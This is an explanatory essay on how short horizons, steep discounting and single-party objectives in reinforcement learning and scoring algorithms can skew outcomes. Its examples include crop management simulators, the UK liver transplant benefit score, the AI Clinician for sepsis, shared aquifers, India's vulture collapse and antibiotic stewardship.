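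Limiting the daily dose is not enough by itself. Tao and colleagues' program never exceeded 160 kg in a day and still reached a total of 19,920 kg. *NDRL* (Xu and He, 2025) instead limits the season's totals in a program for cotton. The reward is based mainly on yield, but the program receives a penalty of 5,370 if it reaches 537 mm of water or 250 kg of nitrogen. Unlike a price, this penalty gives the program no reason to save water or fertiliser when it is well below the limits, though smaller penalties discourage large doses when the crop isn't short of water or nitrogen.

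### Field evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Tao and colleagues planned field experiments in 2022, the *Agri-SCHOLAR* team still describes field trials and pilots with farmers as future work, and Gui and colleagues tested only in simulation. Xu and He used two years of data from a real cotton farm, but only to adjust the simulator. The closest thing to a field trial is a small test of irrigation alone, in which a reinforcement learning controller watered six almond trees for 15 days and used up to 9.5% less water than a common irrigation scheme. This shows that the equipment can work, but 15 days is too short to judge the effect on the harvest or the soil.

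Tao and colleagues tested the program with realistic errors in temperature, rainfall and other measurements. Average profit fell from $1,408 to $1,185, still above the $984 from the growers' guide. But the standard deviation was $422, about twice the remaining advantage, so the program probably did worse than the guide in a fair number of runs. Their Florida results also cover only one season, 1982, while a growers' guide has to work for many.

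Researchers have tested simpler ways of saving nitrogen on real farms. In *Active crop canopy sensors improve nitrogen use efficiency in dryland maize*, Kortbein, Bathke and colleagues (2026) studied sensors that measure light reflected by leaves, so that a machine can adjust the nitrogen dose as it crosses the field. They found that the sensors improved nitrogen use efficiency, but also say that inconsistent results and possible yield losses have discouraged farmers from buying such sensors.

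*Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty* (2026) concludes from field trials that growers in the US Corn Belt could apply 12–16% less nitrogen with minimal risk to yield, which would also reduce leaching and emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. It finds that deeper cuts risk losing grain, and it calls for incentives that support both farmers and ecosystems. Tao and colleagues' profit-only policy cut nitrogen by 44% with no loss of yield. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Florida guide recommends a heavy dose for an irrigated crop, but the gap is a reason to expect smaller reductions on real farms than in the simulator.

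## Objectives that stop counting too soon

The reward for Tao and colleagues' maize program ends on harvest day, so the state of the soil after that does not affect the program's score. Some medical systems similarly count a patient's survival only up to a fixed date.

An objective can leave out the future by ending early or by discounting. Both appear in the sum that a reinforcement learning program tries to make as large as possible:

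$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the horizon.

### What a daily discount does to next year

With the daily factor of 0.99 that Tao and colleagues chose, a loss one year away keeps only 2.6% of its weight, because $0.99^{365}$ is about 0.026. A $1,000 loss counts as $26 if it comes in one year, 65 cents in two years, and about a thousandth of a cent in five. Even if the program ran forever, the first year would carry more than 97% of the total weight.

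A daily discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to an interest rate of about 3,800% a year. An economist who discounts at 3% a year would need a daily factor of about 0.99992. Designers rarely intend to discount the future so heavily. They usually choose a factor slightly below one because it makes training more stable, and its effect depends on the time between decisions. If the program makes one decision a year, a factor of 0.99 leaves a harvest 18 years away with 83% of its weight.

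A large enough loss can still matter under a steep discount, but an objective with a fixed end date ignores every loss after that date. Designers who want to account for later effects may have to both extend the end date and reduce the discounting. If Tao and colleagues added a second harvest a year after the first but kept their discount factor, the second harvest would count for 2.6% as much as the first.

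Suppose that deep ploughing adds $40 to the value of this year's harvest and takes $10 from each of the next ten. Under an objective that ends at this year's harvest, ploughing gains $40. If the objective covers the next ten years too but discounts future value by a factor of 0.99 per day, the gain is still $39.74. If it discounts at 3% a year instead, ploughing loses about $45.

### What one season leaves out

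Real ploughing can cause similar delayed harm. Soil organic matter, the decayed remains of plants and manure, holds water and nutrients for later crops. Ploughing reduces it, but usually too slowly to affect the current harvest much.

The benefits of crop rotation also come late. Soybeans, with the help of bacteria in their roots, take nitrogen from the air, so maize planted after them needs less fertiliser. If a program chooses a crop for one year only, its objective leaves out this benefit. Weeds are a similar problem. A few that set seed in autumn may do no harm this season, but their seeds can survive in the soil and produce weeds that compete with crops for years.

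In *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*, Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022) measured the cost of planning nitrogen use only one year ahead. Their simulator carries the soil's carbon and nitrogen over from one year to the next. Each week, a program chose one of 11 doses of nitrogen, from 0 to 150 kg per hectare, for maize in Pennsylvania. The reward was the value of the harvest minus the cost of the nitrogen. The table gives the average yearly profit in dollars per hectare when each policy ran for one, two or five years.

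| Policy | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the full period | 2,050 | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| Trained for one year only | 2,050 | 1,930 | 1,740 |
| Pennsylvania fertiliser advice | 1,860 | 1,650 | 1,570 |
| No fertiliser | 740 | 470 | 380 |

Over five years, the program trained for one year earned $290 a year less than the one trained for five, a loss of 14%. It still earned more than following the standard advice did. The bottom row may explain the loss. Without fertiliser, average profit roughly halves as the run gets longer, presumably because the crop uses up the soil's initial nitrogen. A program trained for one year can use up that nitrogen because lower profits in later years don't count in its training. But its training also never included a field's second year, so some of the loss may be due to inexperience. Training it on single years that start with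 depleted soil would help to separate the two explanations.

A longer horizon did not make the farming cleaner. The trained policies often applied substantially more nitrogen than the standard advice, unlike Tao and colleagues' policies in Florida. Turchetta and colleagues think the policies earned so much more than the advice partly because the advice reflects environmental norms, which the reward left out. Nitrate that washes into a river costs the farmer the price of replacing it but does not otherwise reduce the returns from later harvests. Extending a profit objective by decades would therefore protect the farmer's own soil but do little for the river.

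Turchetta and colleagues also let programs choose each spring whether to plant maize or soybeans, and in which week, with no fertiliser. Over 19 years, the programs, rewarded only for profit, learned a form of rotation: mostly soybeans with an occasional year of maize, because repeated maize yields poorly without added nitrogen. The better version, which was given only the history of past crops, earned $1,360 a year per hectare in training, compared with $1,300 for planting soybeans every year and $1,280 for a fixed cycle of two years of soybeans and one of maize.

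This advantage did not hold up consistently. In later years at the same site, the program earned $1,310 against $1,270 for the fixed cycle, but over 36 years at a second site it earned $1,120 against $1,190. A version that observed the soil's nitrogen averaged about the same there, but its five training runs ranged from $740 to $1,250.

### Why long plans are hard to learn

Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) built *WOFOSTGym*, a crop simulator that includes perennials, which need to be simulated for more than one season because growers make important decisions while the plants are dormant. They trained programs to maximise yield and compared them with a simple schedule of nitrogen and water. The programs did much better than the schedule for wheat over one season, but couldn't match it for jujube, a fruit tree, over three seasons.

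A likely reason is that the effect of a dose appears months later, mixed with the effects of many other decisions. Long simulations also take more computing time. Simulating three years of jujube takes about two seconds, compared with 0.34 seconds for a season of maize, so a million consecutive runs would take about 23 days for jujube and four for maize. WOFOSTGym does not yet support crop rotation.

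Objectives still usually cover a single season. The November 2026 version of *AgriManager*, by Gui and colleagues, uses single-season profit as its default objective for growing a crop. Only one of its eight test settings covers a long period, a 19-year rotation of maize and soybeans in the simulator Turchetta and colleagues used. On a scale where a scripted rotation scores 1, trained language models scored 1.07 and a conventional neural network trained on the same amount of experience scored 0.99. Before training, the language model scored 0.16 with written reasoning and 0.54 without it.

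So training can teach a language model to plan a rotation slightly better than a sensible fixed rule. But the objective in this test is gross revenue, so soil condition counts only through its effect on the 19 harvests. A policy that left the field exhausted after the last harvest would not be penalised.

### The UK's five-year liver score

The length of time an objective covers can also affect who receives treatment. On 20 March 2018, the UK introduced a national scheme for matching livers from brain-dead donors to patients. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to a transplant centre rather than a named patient, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

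For most patients, the national scheme uses a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines it as a patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The calculation uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient, as *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* describes. If $A$ is the number of years a patient would live with the transplant and $B$ the number without it, the score is in effect

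$$\mathbb{E}[\min(A, 5)] - \mathbb{E}[\min(B, 5)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what might happen. Any years after the fifth add nothing.

Consider two invented patients who could both use the same liver:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with the transplant | 40 | 12 |
| Years of life without it | 3 | 1 |
| Full gain in years | 37 | 11 |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 4 |

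The younger patient would gain more than three times as many years, but the older one has twice the score and gets the liver. The younger patient would come first only if the cut-off were later than 14 years.

The records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease, assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, show a similar pattern. Patients aged 25 to 49 were as ill as those aged 60 or over by the standard UK measure of severity, but their typical score was 706 days of benefit, compared with 1,317 for the older group. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,573 days for the younger patients and 1,599 for the older, out of a possible 1,826. Nearly all of the difference in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 861 days for the younger patients and 263 for the older.

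In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why predicted survival after a transplant has so little effect on the score. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so the prediction is around 4.5 years for most groups. The score therefore mainly ranks people by how soon they would die without a new liver, although it was meant to account for the benefit of the transplant as well.

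The cut-off may not be the only problem. Predicted survival without a transplant differs threefold between equally ill patients, which is surprising. Age is a real risk, but the waiting-list data may also be biased, because patients leave the list when they receive a liver. If so, a longer horizon would help younger patients without correcting the whole error.

### Warnings, replies and a slow revision

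Narayanan and colleagues report that in 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the five-year cap would underestimate the years younger patients stood to gain. The developers had chosen five years because those data were readily available and longer follow-up data were not.

The dispute became public in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, and another 285 through other routes.

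These figures show that younger patients can receive a liver through the score. Judging whether they have a fair chance of one would also require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives.

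*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, supports the second claim. It found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. The scheme also replaced regional allocation with national allocation, so some of the improvement may have come from sending livers to places with sicker patients. Even so, returning to the old system might well lead to more deaths.

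There is also a good argument for putting urgent patients first. If the 65-year-old in the example gets this liver and another arrives within three years, both patients live. This works only if the younger patient can safely wait and another liver is likely to come. A finding quoted in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) casts doubt on this: the predicted benefit is greater for older patients, even those not ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for the UK waiting list, than for many younger patients with very urgent disease.

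NHS Blood and Transplant said in *National Liver Offering Scheme* that it expected the scheme to increase the number of life-years gained, but the five-year cap works against that aim. The patient with the most years to gain need not always come first, and many people would object to counting every remaining year, since that would put almost any 30-year-old ahead of a 65-year-old who was about to die. If the UK wants to prioritise urgent cases, it would be better to say so and use a score designed for that.

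The first version of the score predicted that cancer patients would survive longer than similar patients without cancer, and for about three years it rarely allocated livers to cancer patients. The health service corrected this in a 2022 revision but kept the five-year cap.

A wider review followed, and in March 2025 the charity British Liver Trust, in *Your voice matters* (2025), asked patients whether they thought the scheme should continue in its current form. By September, the draft recommendations included scoring patients by need and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. Responding to the draft, PSC Support (2025), which represents people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, called it "deeply concerning" that the health service had not made previously agreed adjustments in over five years.

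Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced in December that the review was complete and implementation would come next, but gave no date for a new score. Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant have been examining the likely effect of the recommendations.

Scoring by need would ignore the years after a transplant, but it could still be fairer to younger patients, because the two age groups in Edinburgh were equally ill on the usual severity measures. A short horizon does the most harm when a score is presented as a measure of lifetime benefit but counts only the early part, in which young and old patients differ little.

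### The "AI Clinician" and 90-day survival

An influential early experiment in AI treatment measured outcomes over a much shorter period. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the "AI Clinician", a reinforcement learning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive care stays. Every four hours, it recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It received a reward only at the end, plus 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not.

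A patient who died on day 91 therefore counted as a complete success, as did one who survived with severe disability. However, the main criticisms concerned the evidence that the policy worked. Komorowski and colleagues found that patients died least often when their doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. But doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, so the difference in deaths may reflect how ill the patients were, as with asthma in the pneumonia records.

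In a 2019 paper on reinforcement learning in healthcare, Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned about such hidden differences. They also pointed out that few patients in a large database will have received the whole sequence of treatments that a new policy recommends, so an estimate that seems to rest on thousands of patients may depend on a handful.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Two large randomised trials later tested broadly similar approaches, without the AI. In the European CLASSIC trial of 2022, 42.3% of patients on restricted fluids died within 90 days, compared with 42.1% under standard care. In the American CLOVERS trial of 2023, which combined less fluid with earlier vasopressors, the figures were 14.0% and 14.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither trial tested doses tailored to each patient, so they don't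 refute the AI Clinician, but they suggest that its average advice was no great improvement, even on the 90-day measure it was trained to optimise.

### When a short horizon is reasonable

The sepsis trials also illustrate the best argument for short horizons. Because each patient's result was known after 90 days, researchers could find out within a few years that restricting fluids made little difference. A trial that measured 20-year survival would finish long after doctors had changed the treatment.

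The liver score has the same difficulty. Developers who wanted 14 years of follow-up in 2018 would have had to rely on patients who had transplants by 2004, and surgery and drugs have changed since then. Long forecasts can also go wrong in ways that short ones do not. Turchetta and colleagues' crop planners did worse than a fixed rotation when applied to a new site over 36 years, and a farmer would have needed many harvests to notice.

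These are good reasons to be cautious about long forecasts, but they don't justify giving the distant future no value. In the liver example, if the estimate of 40 years for the younger patient were twice the true figure, the transplant would still give that patient 17 extra years, compared with 11 for the older one. Even a rough estimate of survival after year five would therefore rank the two correctly by life-years, which the precise five-year figure fails to do.

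A short horizon matters more when the options differ a lot after it ends. Five years may be long enough to compare two surgical techniques for the same patient, but it is too short to compare a 30-year-old with a 65-year-old, because most of the difference between them comes later. Similarly, one season may be enough to decide when to irrigate wheat, but not to choose between ploughing and leaving the soil unploughed.

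Designers can sometimes keep a short horizon and add a value for whatever is left at the end:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T + \gamma^T V(s_T)$$

Here $V(s_T)$ estimates the future value of the final state $s_T$. For a farm, it could be the value of the nitrogen and organic matter still in the soil at harvest. The program then needs to simulate only one season, and its designers can revise $V$ as they learn more. *Agri-SCHOLAR*'s charge for lost soil carbon is a partial version of $V$, although it reflects climate damage rather than the carbon's value to the farmer's next crop.

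## Costs that fall on others: aquifers, ecosystems and drug resistance

The goal of a program that serves one farm doesn't include protecting the well next door, even if the program plans for the long term. A cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides is an *externality*. Medicine has the same problem when a system serves one patient at a time.

### A hundred farms on one aquifer

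Suppose 100 farms pump from the same aquifer. An extra round of irrigation earns one farm $100 but lowers the water table slightly. This makes pumping more expensive and shortens the life of every well, costing each of the 100 farms $2. A system that serves one farm compares $100 with $2 and recommends pumping. That farm gains $98, but the other 99 lose $198 in total, so the group is $100 worse off.

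The table shows what happens as more farms take the same advice.

| Farms that pump | Each farm that pumps | Each farm that does not | All 100 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |
| 30 | +$40 | −$60 | −$3,000 |
| 50 | $0 | −$100 | −$5,000 |
| 100 | −$100 | – | −$10,000 |

When every farm pumps, each loses $100. But a farm that stops on its own gives up $100 to save itself $2, so no farm has a reason to stop.

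More accurate advice can therefore increase the loss. If only 30 of the 100 farmers would have noticed that extra irrigation pays, an accurate adviser that tells all of them more than triples the damage. A trial comparing users of the adviser with non-users in the same district would probably miss this, because both groups share the cost of the falling water table equally. Farms that pump still earn $100 more than farms that don't in every row where both exist, so a researcher would conclude that the adviser works.

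Good advice also saves some water. Let $b$ be what a use of water earns the farm, $c$ its cost to each farm, and $n$ the number of farms. The extra water is worth pumping if

$$b > c \ \text{ (for one farm)} \qquad\qquad b > nc \ \text{ (for the group)}$$

Here the thresholds are $2 and $200. A good adviser stops irrigation that earns less than $2, which helps everybody, and encourages irrigation that earns between $2 and $200, which harms the group. Whether the advice helps or harms the group overall depends on how much pointless irrigation there was before the advice.

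Whether the system recommends pumping also depends on whose income it maximises. If one company manages 51 of the farms and maximises their combined income, it counts $102 of cost against the $100 gain from pumping and leaves the water in the ground. If the company instead sells advice to all 100 farms and scores each recommendation on the profit of the farm that receives it, it will advise every farm to pump.

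Water moves slowly through real aquifers, so most of the harm from a farm's pumping falls on its nearest neighbours. The problem is familiar in western Kansas, where farms draw on the Ogallala, the largest freshwater aquifer in North America. In *Does Flexibility Save Water*, a talk for Kansas farmers and landowners, Cameron-Harp notes that water levels in the state fell by more than 1.5 feet in a single recent year and that recharge in the west is negligible compared with pumping. Irrigated land sells for about 71% more than comparable dry land, so owners have a reason to make the water last, but each keeps only part of what they leave in the ground.

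### Where the saved water goes

*The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, 2018) argues that more efficient irrigation rarely leaves more water for the public, even though a farm that wastes less water should need to pump less.

Part of the reason is that much of the water a farm appears to waste flows back into aquifers and streams. Suppose a farm pumps 100 units, of which the crop uses 60 and 40 seep back into the aquifer. New equipment gets 90% of the water to the crop, so the farm could grow the same crop by pumping 67 units, and the aquifer would still lose 60. If the farmer instead waters a fifth more land, the farm pumps 80 units, the crops use 72 and 8 seep back. The pump's meter records a 20% saving, but the aquifer loses 20% more than before. *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Perry and Williams) warns that the reduced stream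 flow and recharge can be very costly for other water users.

Some water savings are real, such as when the water would otherwise have evaporated from bare soil or drained somewhere too salty to use. Less drainage also means less leached nitrate, but reducing leaching can conflict with refilling groundwater. In some districts, *Agri-SCHOLAR*'s penalty for drainage would steer the program away from refilling the neighbours' wells.

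The other part of the reason is how farmers respond. Efficient equipment lowers the cost of getting an inch of water to a crop, so farmers may profit from irrigating more land or growing thirstier crops. *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction* (Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell, 2014) examines farms in western Kansas that had converted their sprinklers so that the nozzles hung close to the crop. State and national programmes subsidised the conversion to save groundwater, but extraction rose on average, partly because farmers changed their crops.

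This standard example of the paradox may be wrong. Cameron-Harp and Hendricks (2025), in *Efficiency and Water Use*, examined two changes of irrigation technology and found that the usual statistical method gets the sign of the effect on pumping wrong. The method compares newly converted farms with all others, including those that converted earlier. If an early adopter's water use is still falling by 20 units a year as the farmer learns to use the equipment, and a farm that has just converted cuts its use by 5, the comparison makes it look as if the new adopter increased its use by 15. Using a method that avoids this error, Cameron-Harp and Hendricks found no significant evidence that efficiency raised extraction.

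The Kansas evidence no longer supports the strong claim that efficient equipment makes farms pump more, but that doesn't mean the equipment saves much water. Cameron-Harp still tells farmers that it "does not automatically save water" unless something also limits total water use. Golden, Rudnick and colleagues (2025), in *Is Irrigation Water Use Efficiency Important*, say that efficiency alone does not work in a state where legal limits have cut pumping.

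Evidence from elsewhere is similarly mixed. Since 2014, California has spent over $123 million subsidising projects that include soil-moisture sensors, weather-based irrigation schedules and drip systems. The state estimates that these save 144,545 acre-feet of water a year. Picciotto (2025), in *A Clean SWEEP*, compared applicants who received money with similar applicants who didn't and found no significant average effect on crops or water consumption. Farms that installed micro-irrigation used less water, but farms with other projects used more, which cancelled out the saving. Farms with access to river or canal water switched to crops that need more water, but farms that relied on groundwater alone did not, which is mildly reassuring for aquifers.

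Shi (2026), in *Agricultural water sustainability under threat from the water use efficiency paradox*, found that 15 major crops in China yielded more food energy per cubic metre of water each year from 1991 to 2019. Over the same period, the crops' use of water from rivers and aquifers rose by 1.36 cubic kilometres a year. The pattern has weakened since 2010. These trends don't establish that greater efficiency caused the higher water use, and China was also producing far more food by the end of the period. They do show that a country can become steadily more efficient for three decades without easing the pressure on its water.

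### From nozzles to AI

Tests of automated irrigation mostly measure a single plot. In *Design and evaluation of a solar powered smart irrigation system* (2025), a system guided by soil-moisture sensors used 255.7 litres per square metre in July, 25% less than the 341 litres used by conventional irrigation. In February it saved 35%. These are good results for the plot, but the test did not include a farmer who could use the saved water on another field. Tri-State Livestock News' *Where artificial intelligence meets water stewardship in agriculture* (2026) reports that researchers and companies are still exploring how AI could reduce groundwater use.

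The claim that AI depletes aquifers is therefore an inference from older technology and from simulations. Its strength depends on what the AI decides. A scheduler that only times irrigation for a crop the farmer has already chosen resembles a better nozzle, and the Kansas and California results suggest that its average effect on an aquifer could be close to zero. A planner that also chooses the crop could do more damage. A farmer with a better nozzle still has to notice that a thirstier crop would now be profitable, whereas a planner that maximises profit will search for such opportunities. The simulated maize program used six times as much water when water was free.

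Existing water rights may not prevent this. The average group of rights in Cameron-Harp's Kansas data allows 376 acre-feet a year, and its holders pump 167. Most farms could pump much more before reaching their legal limit.

### One adviser, many fields

When many farms use the same algorithm, they share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 farms each rely on their own judgement, and each has an independent 1% chance of ruining its crop in a given year. On average ten farms fail each year, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in a million. Now suppose all of them follow one algorithm that has a 1% chance each year of ruining every crop. The average is still ten farms a year, but all 1,000 fail together once a century on average, and none fail in the other years.

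Each farmer faces the same 1% risk in both cases, so an objective that covers only one farm gives no reason to prefer the first. The difference matters to everyone else, because ten farmers whose farms fail can buy feed from their neighbours and claim on their insurance, while 1,000 failures at once may bankrupt the insurer and raise food prices.

Farms that use the same AI system are more likely to fail together if their fields are similar, because the same weather and soil will expose the same flaw. If a whole district had used *Agri-SCHOLAR* without its limits, every farm might have flooded in the same week.

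Plant breeding has already produced a failure of this kind. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. Most hybrids then carried the same genetic trait, which spared seed companies from removing tassels by hand. The trait also happened to make the plants vulnerable to one strain of the fungus. Each seed company and grower had made a sensible choice.

Uniform advice also speeds up resistance to pesticides. A spray kills the susceptible weeds or insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed. Their seeds, pollen or young then spread to farms that may never have used the product. In 1996, American farmers began planting soybeans that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate. Glyphosate was cheap and killed almost every other plant, so many growers used little else. Within about ten years, Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed, was surviving glyphosate in Georgia cotton fields.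 An AI adviser that picks the most profitable weedkiller for each field would recommend the same one for most fields.

The usual way to slow resistance costs the individual farm money. Growers who plant maize that makes its own insecticide generally have to include a refuge of ordinary maize, where susceptible insects survive and mate with resistant ones. An adviser scored on one farm's profit would leave the refuge out. Using one system across many farms is dangerous mainly when its objective is limited to one farm's profit. A system that managed a whole region and counted the region's losses could place refuges and rotate chemicals between farms better than hundreds of growers acting separately.

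### Yield and wildlife

There is strong evidence that yield-focused farming harms wildlife, though it comes from decades of conventional methods. In 2023 Stanislas Rigal and colleagues published an analysis of bird counts from more than 20,000 sites in 28 European countries. They found that farmland birds had declined by more than half since 1980, and identified intensive farming, especially pesticides and fertiliser, as the main pressure on bird populations.

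A good argument for high yields is that they need less land. If farmers get the same harvest from half the area, the other half could be forest. In 2011 Ben Phalan and colleagues compared intensive farming on a smaller area with gentler farming on a larger one in Ghana and northern India, and found that more species of birds and trees would do better with the intensive farming. As with irrigation, the difficulty is that higher yields also make farming more profitable, so someone may plough the spared land unless something protects it. Whether an AI system that raises yields helps or harms wildlife could therefore depend on whether the country protects its forests.

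Some of the harm to ecosystems also reaches people. The economist Eyal Frank found in 2024 that American farmers used about 31% more insecticide in counties where a disease had killed insect-eating bats, and that infant deaths there also rose. A farmer's accounts would include the cost of the extra insecticide but not the infant deaths.

### India's vultures

Frank also helped to measure a much larger ecological cost, which nobody had foreseen and which did not involve AI. In *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, Frank and Sudarshan (2024) studied how people in India were affected after a painkiller for cattle killed most of the country's vultures.

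Diclofenac is a common painkiller for humans. After its patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian companies began to sell cheap versions, and from 1994 farmers gave it to their cattle. It worked well and did the cattle no harm. But vultures that fed on the carcass of a treated animal developed kidney failure and died within weeks. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, and in a few years their number fell by over 95%.

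A group of vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes. Without vultures, carcasses rotted in fields and on dumps, or people threw them into rivers. Dogs and rats ate some of the meat, but they leave flesh behind and spread diseases, including rabies.

No one had counted vultures by district before the collapse, so Frank and Sudarshan used habitat maps to separate districts that had probably had many from those that had few. Death rates in the two groups moved together until 1993 and then diverged. In the districts suited to vultures, deaths from all causes rose by 4.7% relative to the others. This amounts to 104,386 extra deaths a year in a population of 430 million. Economists have estimated the value of a life in India at $665,000, which puts the damage at $69.4 billion a year.

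These numbers depend on the assumption that nothing else raised deaths in the vulture districts after 1994. Frank and Sudarshan checked this in several ways, such as testing whether the effect was concentrated in those that also had many livestock. Official records miss about half of all deaths, which makes the totals less certain than the trend. The comparison districts had also lost some vultures, so the true effect may be larger.

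In the aquifer example, everyone can know about the harm, and the only problem is that no single farm bears it. Researchers did not identify diclofenac as the cause of the vulture deaths until 2004, ten years after farmers started using it. An AI adviser choosing cattle medicines in 1995 would have recommended the drug even if its objective had included penalties for many environmental harms, because nobody could have known to include one for poisoning vultures. The only protection against an unknown effect like this is to monitor what happens beyond the farm and to be able to stop quickly. An adviser that moved every farm to a new drug in one season would leave less time to notice the harm and stop.

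Knowing that diclofenac killed vultures was not enough to end its use in livestock. India banned the drug for animals in 2006, but surveys up to 2018 found that farmers were still using it, sometimes by buying doses meant for people. It remained a cheap and effective treatment for a sick cow, and the harm still fell on others.

### The best antibiotic for one patient

Each course of antibiotics slightly reduces the drug's power to cure future patients, much as pumping depletes the aquifer. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Lee and Liu, 2026) cites an estimate that drug-resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

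A doctor who has to treat an infection straight away seldom knows which bacterium is responsible. A broad-spectrum antibiotic kills many kinds, so it often has the best chance of working. But it also kills harmless gut bacteria that compete with resistant strains for space and food. The resistant strains then multiply and can pass to other people. A narrow-spectrum drug leaves more of the competitors alive.

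Lee and Blumberg (2026), in *abx_amr_simulator*, a software package for training prescribing programs, write this conflict into the reward:

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{individual}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{community}}$$

The first term measures the benefit to the patients being treated, and the second falls as resistance rises. The designer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a narrow drug cures 90 of every 100 patients, while a broad one cures 95 but causes ten failed treatments among later patients. With $\lambda = 0$, the program chooses the broad drug, gaining five cures now and losing ten later. It switches to the narrow drug once $\lambda$ is above one third. Setting $\lambda$ to one half gives later patients the same weight as present ones.

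Even with $\lambda = 0$, a program may benefit from limiting its prescriptions. In Lee and Blumberg's simulator, it keeps treating patients from the same community, so growing resistance makes its own later treatments fail more often. If it plans far enough ahead, it will account for some of this harm, as would a company that managed most of the farms on an aquifer. A tool that scores each prescription separately doesn't account for these later failures.

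Lee and Liu trained a program on a reward that penalises resistance, in a simulated ward of 200 patients over 30 days. At the end, the average resistant share of patients' bacteria was 48%, compared with 63% when drugs were chosen at random. The program cured 48% of infected patients, compared with 33% under random prescribing. Yet it chose the broad-spectrum drug more often than random prescribing did (57% against 34%), mainly for severe cases.

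Random prescribing is a weak baseline, and Lee and Liu did not train a program to optimise only for the patient being treated, so the experiment can't show how much the resistance penalty achieved. They also wrote much of the desired behaviour into the reward, with a bonus for giving severe patients the broad drug and a large penalty for giving it to mild ones. The program trained with the highest resistance penalty produced more resistance and fewer cures than those trained with lower ones. It almost stopped using the broad drug, and Lee and Liu suggest that severely ill patients then stayed infectious for longer. They trained only one program at each setting, so this result could be chance, but a penalty meant to reduce resistance could plausibly increase it in this way.

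Algorithms tested on real patients' records give more encouraging results. *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* (Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) covers uncomplicated urinary tract infections, which affect half of all women at some point. Its models use a patient's health record to predict which antibiotics will work, and the algorithm then recommends the narrowest of those. On the records of 3,629 patients, it chose 67% fewer broader "second-line" drugs than the doctors had, and 18% fewer drugs to which the bacteria were resistant.

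In these records, there was little conflict between the patient's interests and everyone else's. Doctors had been prescribing broad drugs because they were unsure whether narrower ones would work, a habit that *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* (2025) attributes to fear of treatment failure. Better predictions made much of this broad prescribing unnecessary, much as the profit-only maize program cut pollution by cutting waste. Some conflict remained, however. Where the doctor had chosen a second-line drug and the algorithm a first-line one, the first-line drug would have worked in 1,066 of 1,157 cases, but the other 91 patients' first treatment would have failed.

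An algorithm that maximises the chance of a cure will always choose a broad drug with a 98% chance of working over a narrow one with a 97% chance, so the predictions alone would not have protected anyone else. Kanjilal and colleagues avoided this by setting their algorithm to favour narrow drugs. Careful doctors could have achieved part of the gain without the algorithm. CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment* reports that perfect use of the existing guidelines would have led to a similar rate of ineffective choices, about 10.7%.

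A newer algorithm weighs the risk of drug resistance against other features of an antibiotic. Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, asked 49 British clinicians to rank hypothetical antibiotics by features such as side effects, whether a patient can take them by mouth, and their World Health Organization category. The WHO puts antibiotics that are less likely to promote resistance in a group called Access, and the United Nations wants that group to make up 70% of antibiotic use. The algorithm turns the rankings into weights for each feature, then multiplies each drug's total score by the chance that it will work, so a useless drug scores zero however little resistance it causes. It gives more weight to the chance of a cure for sicker patients.

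Howard and colleagues compared its choices with what doctors had actually prescribed for 336 emergency patients in Boston.

| Share of patients given a drug that | Algorithm | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| worked against their bacteria | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| worked and was in the Access group | 75.6% | 11.9% |
| worked and could be taken by mouth | 69.0% | 22.6% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, so the algorithm matched the doctors on effectiveness while using far more of the preferred drugs. The comparison slightly favours the algorithm, because most of these doctors were not trying to meet the WHO standard. The records run from 2008 to 2019, and the WHO introduced its categories only in 2017.

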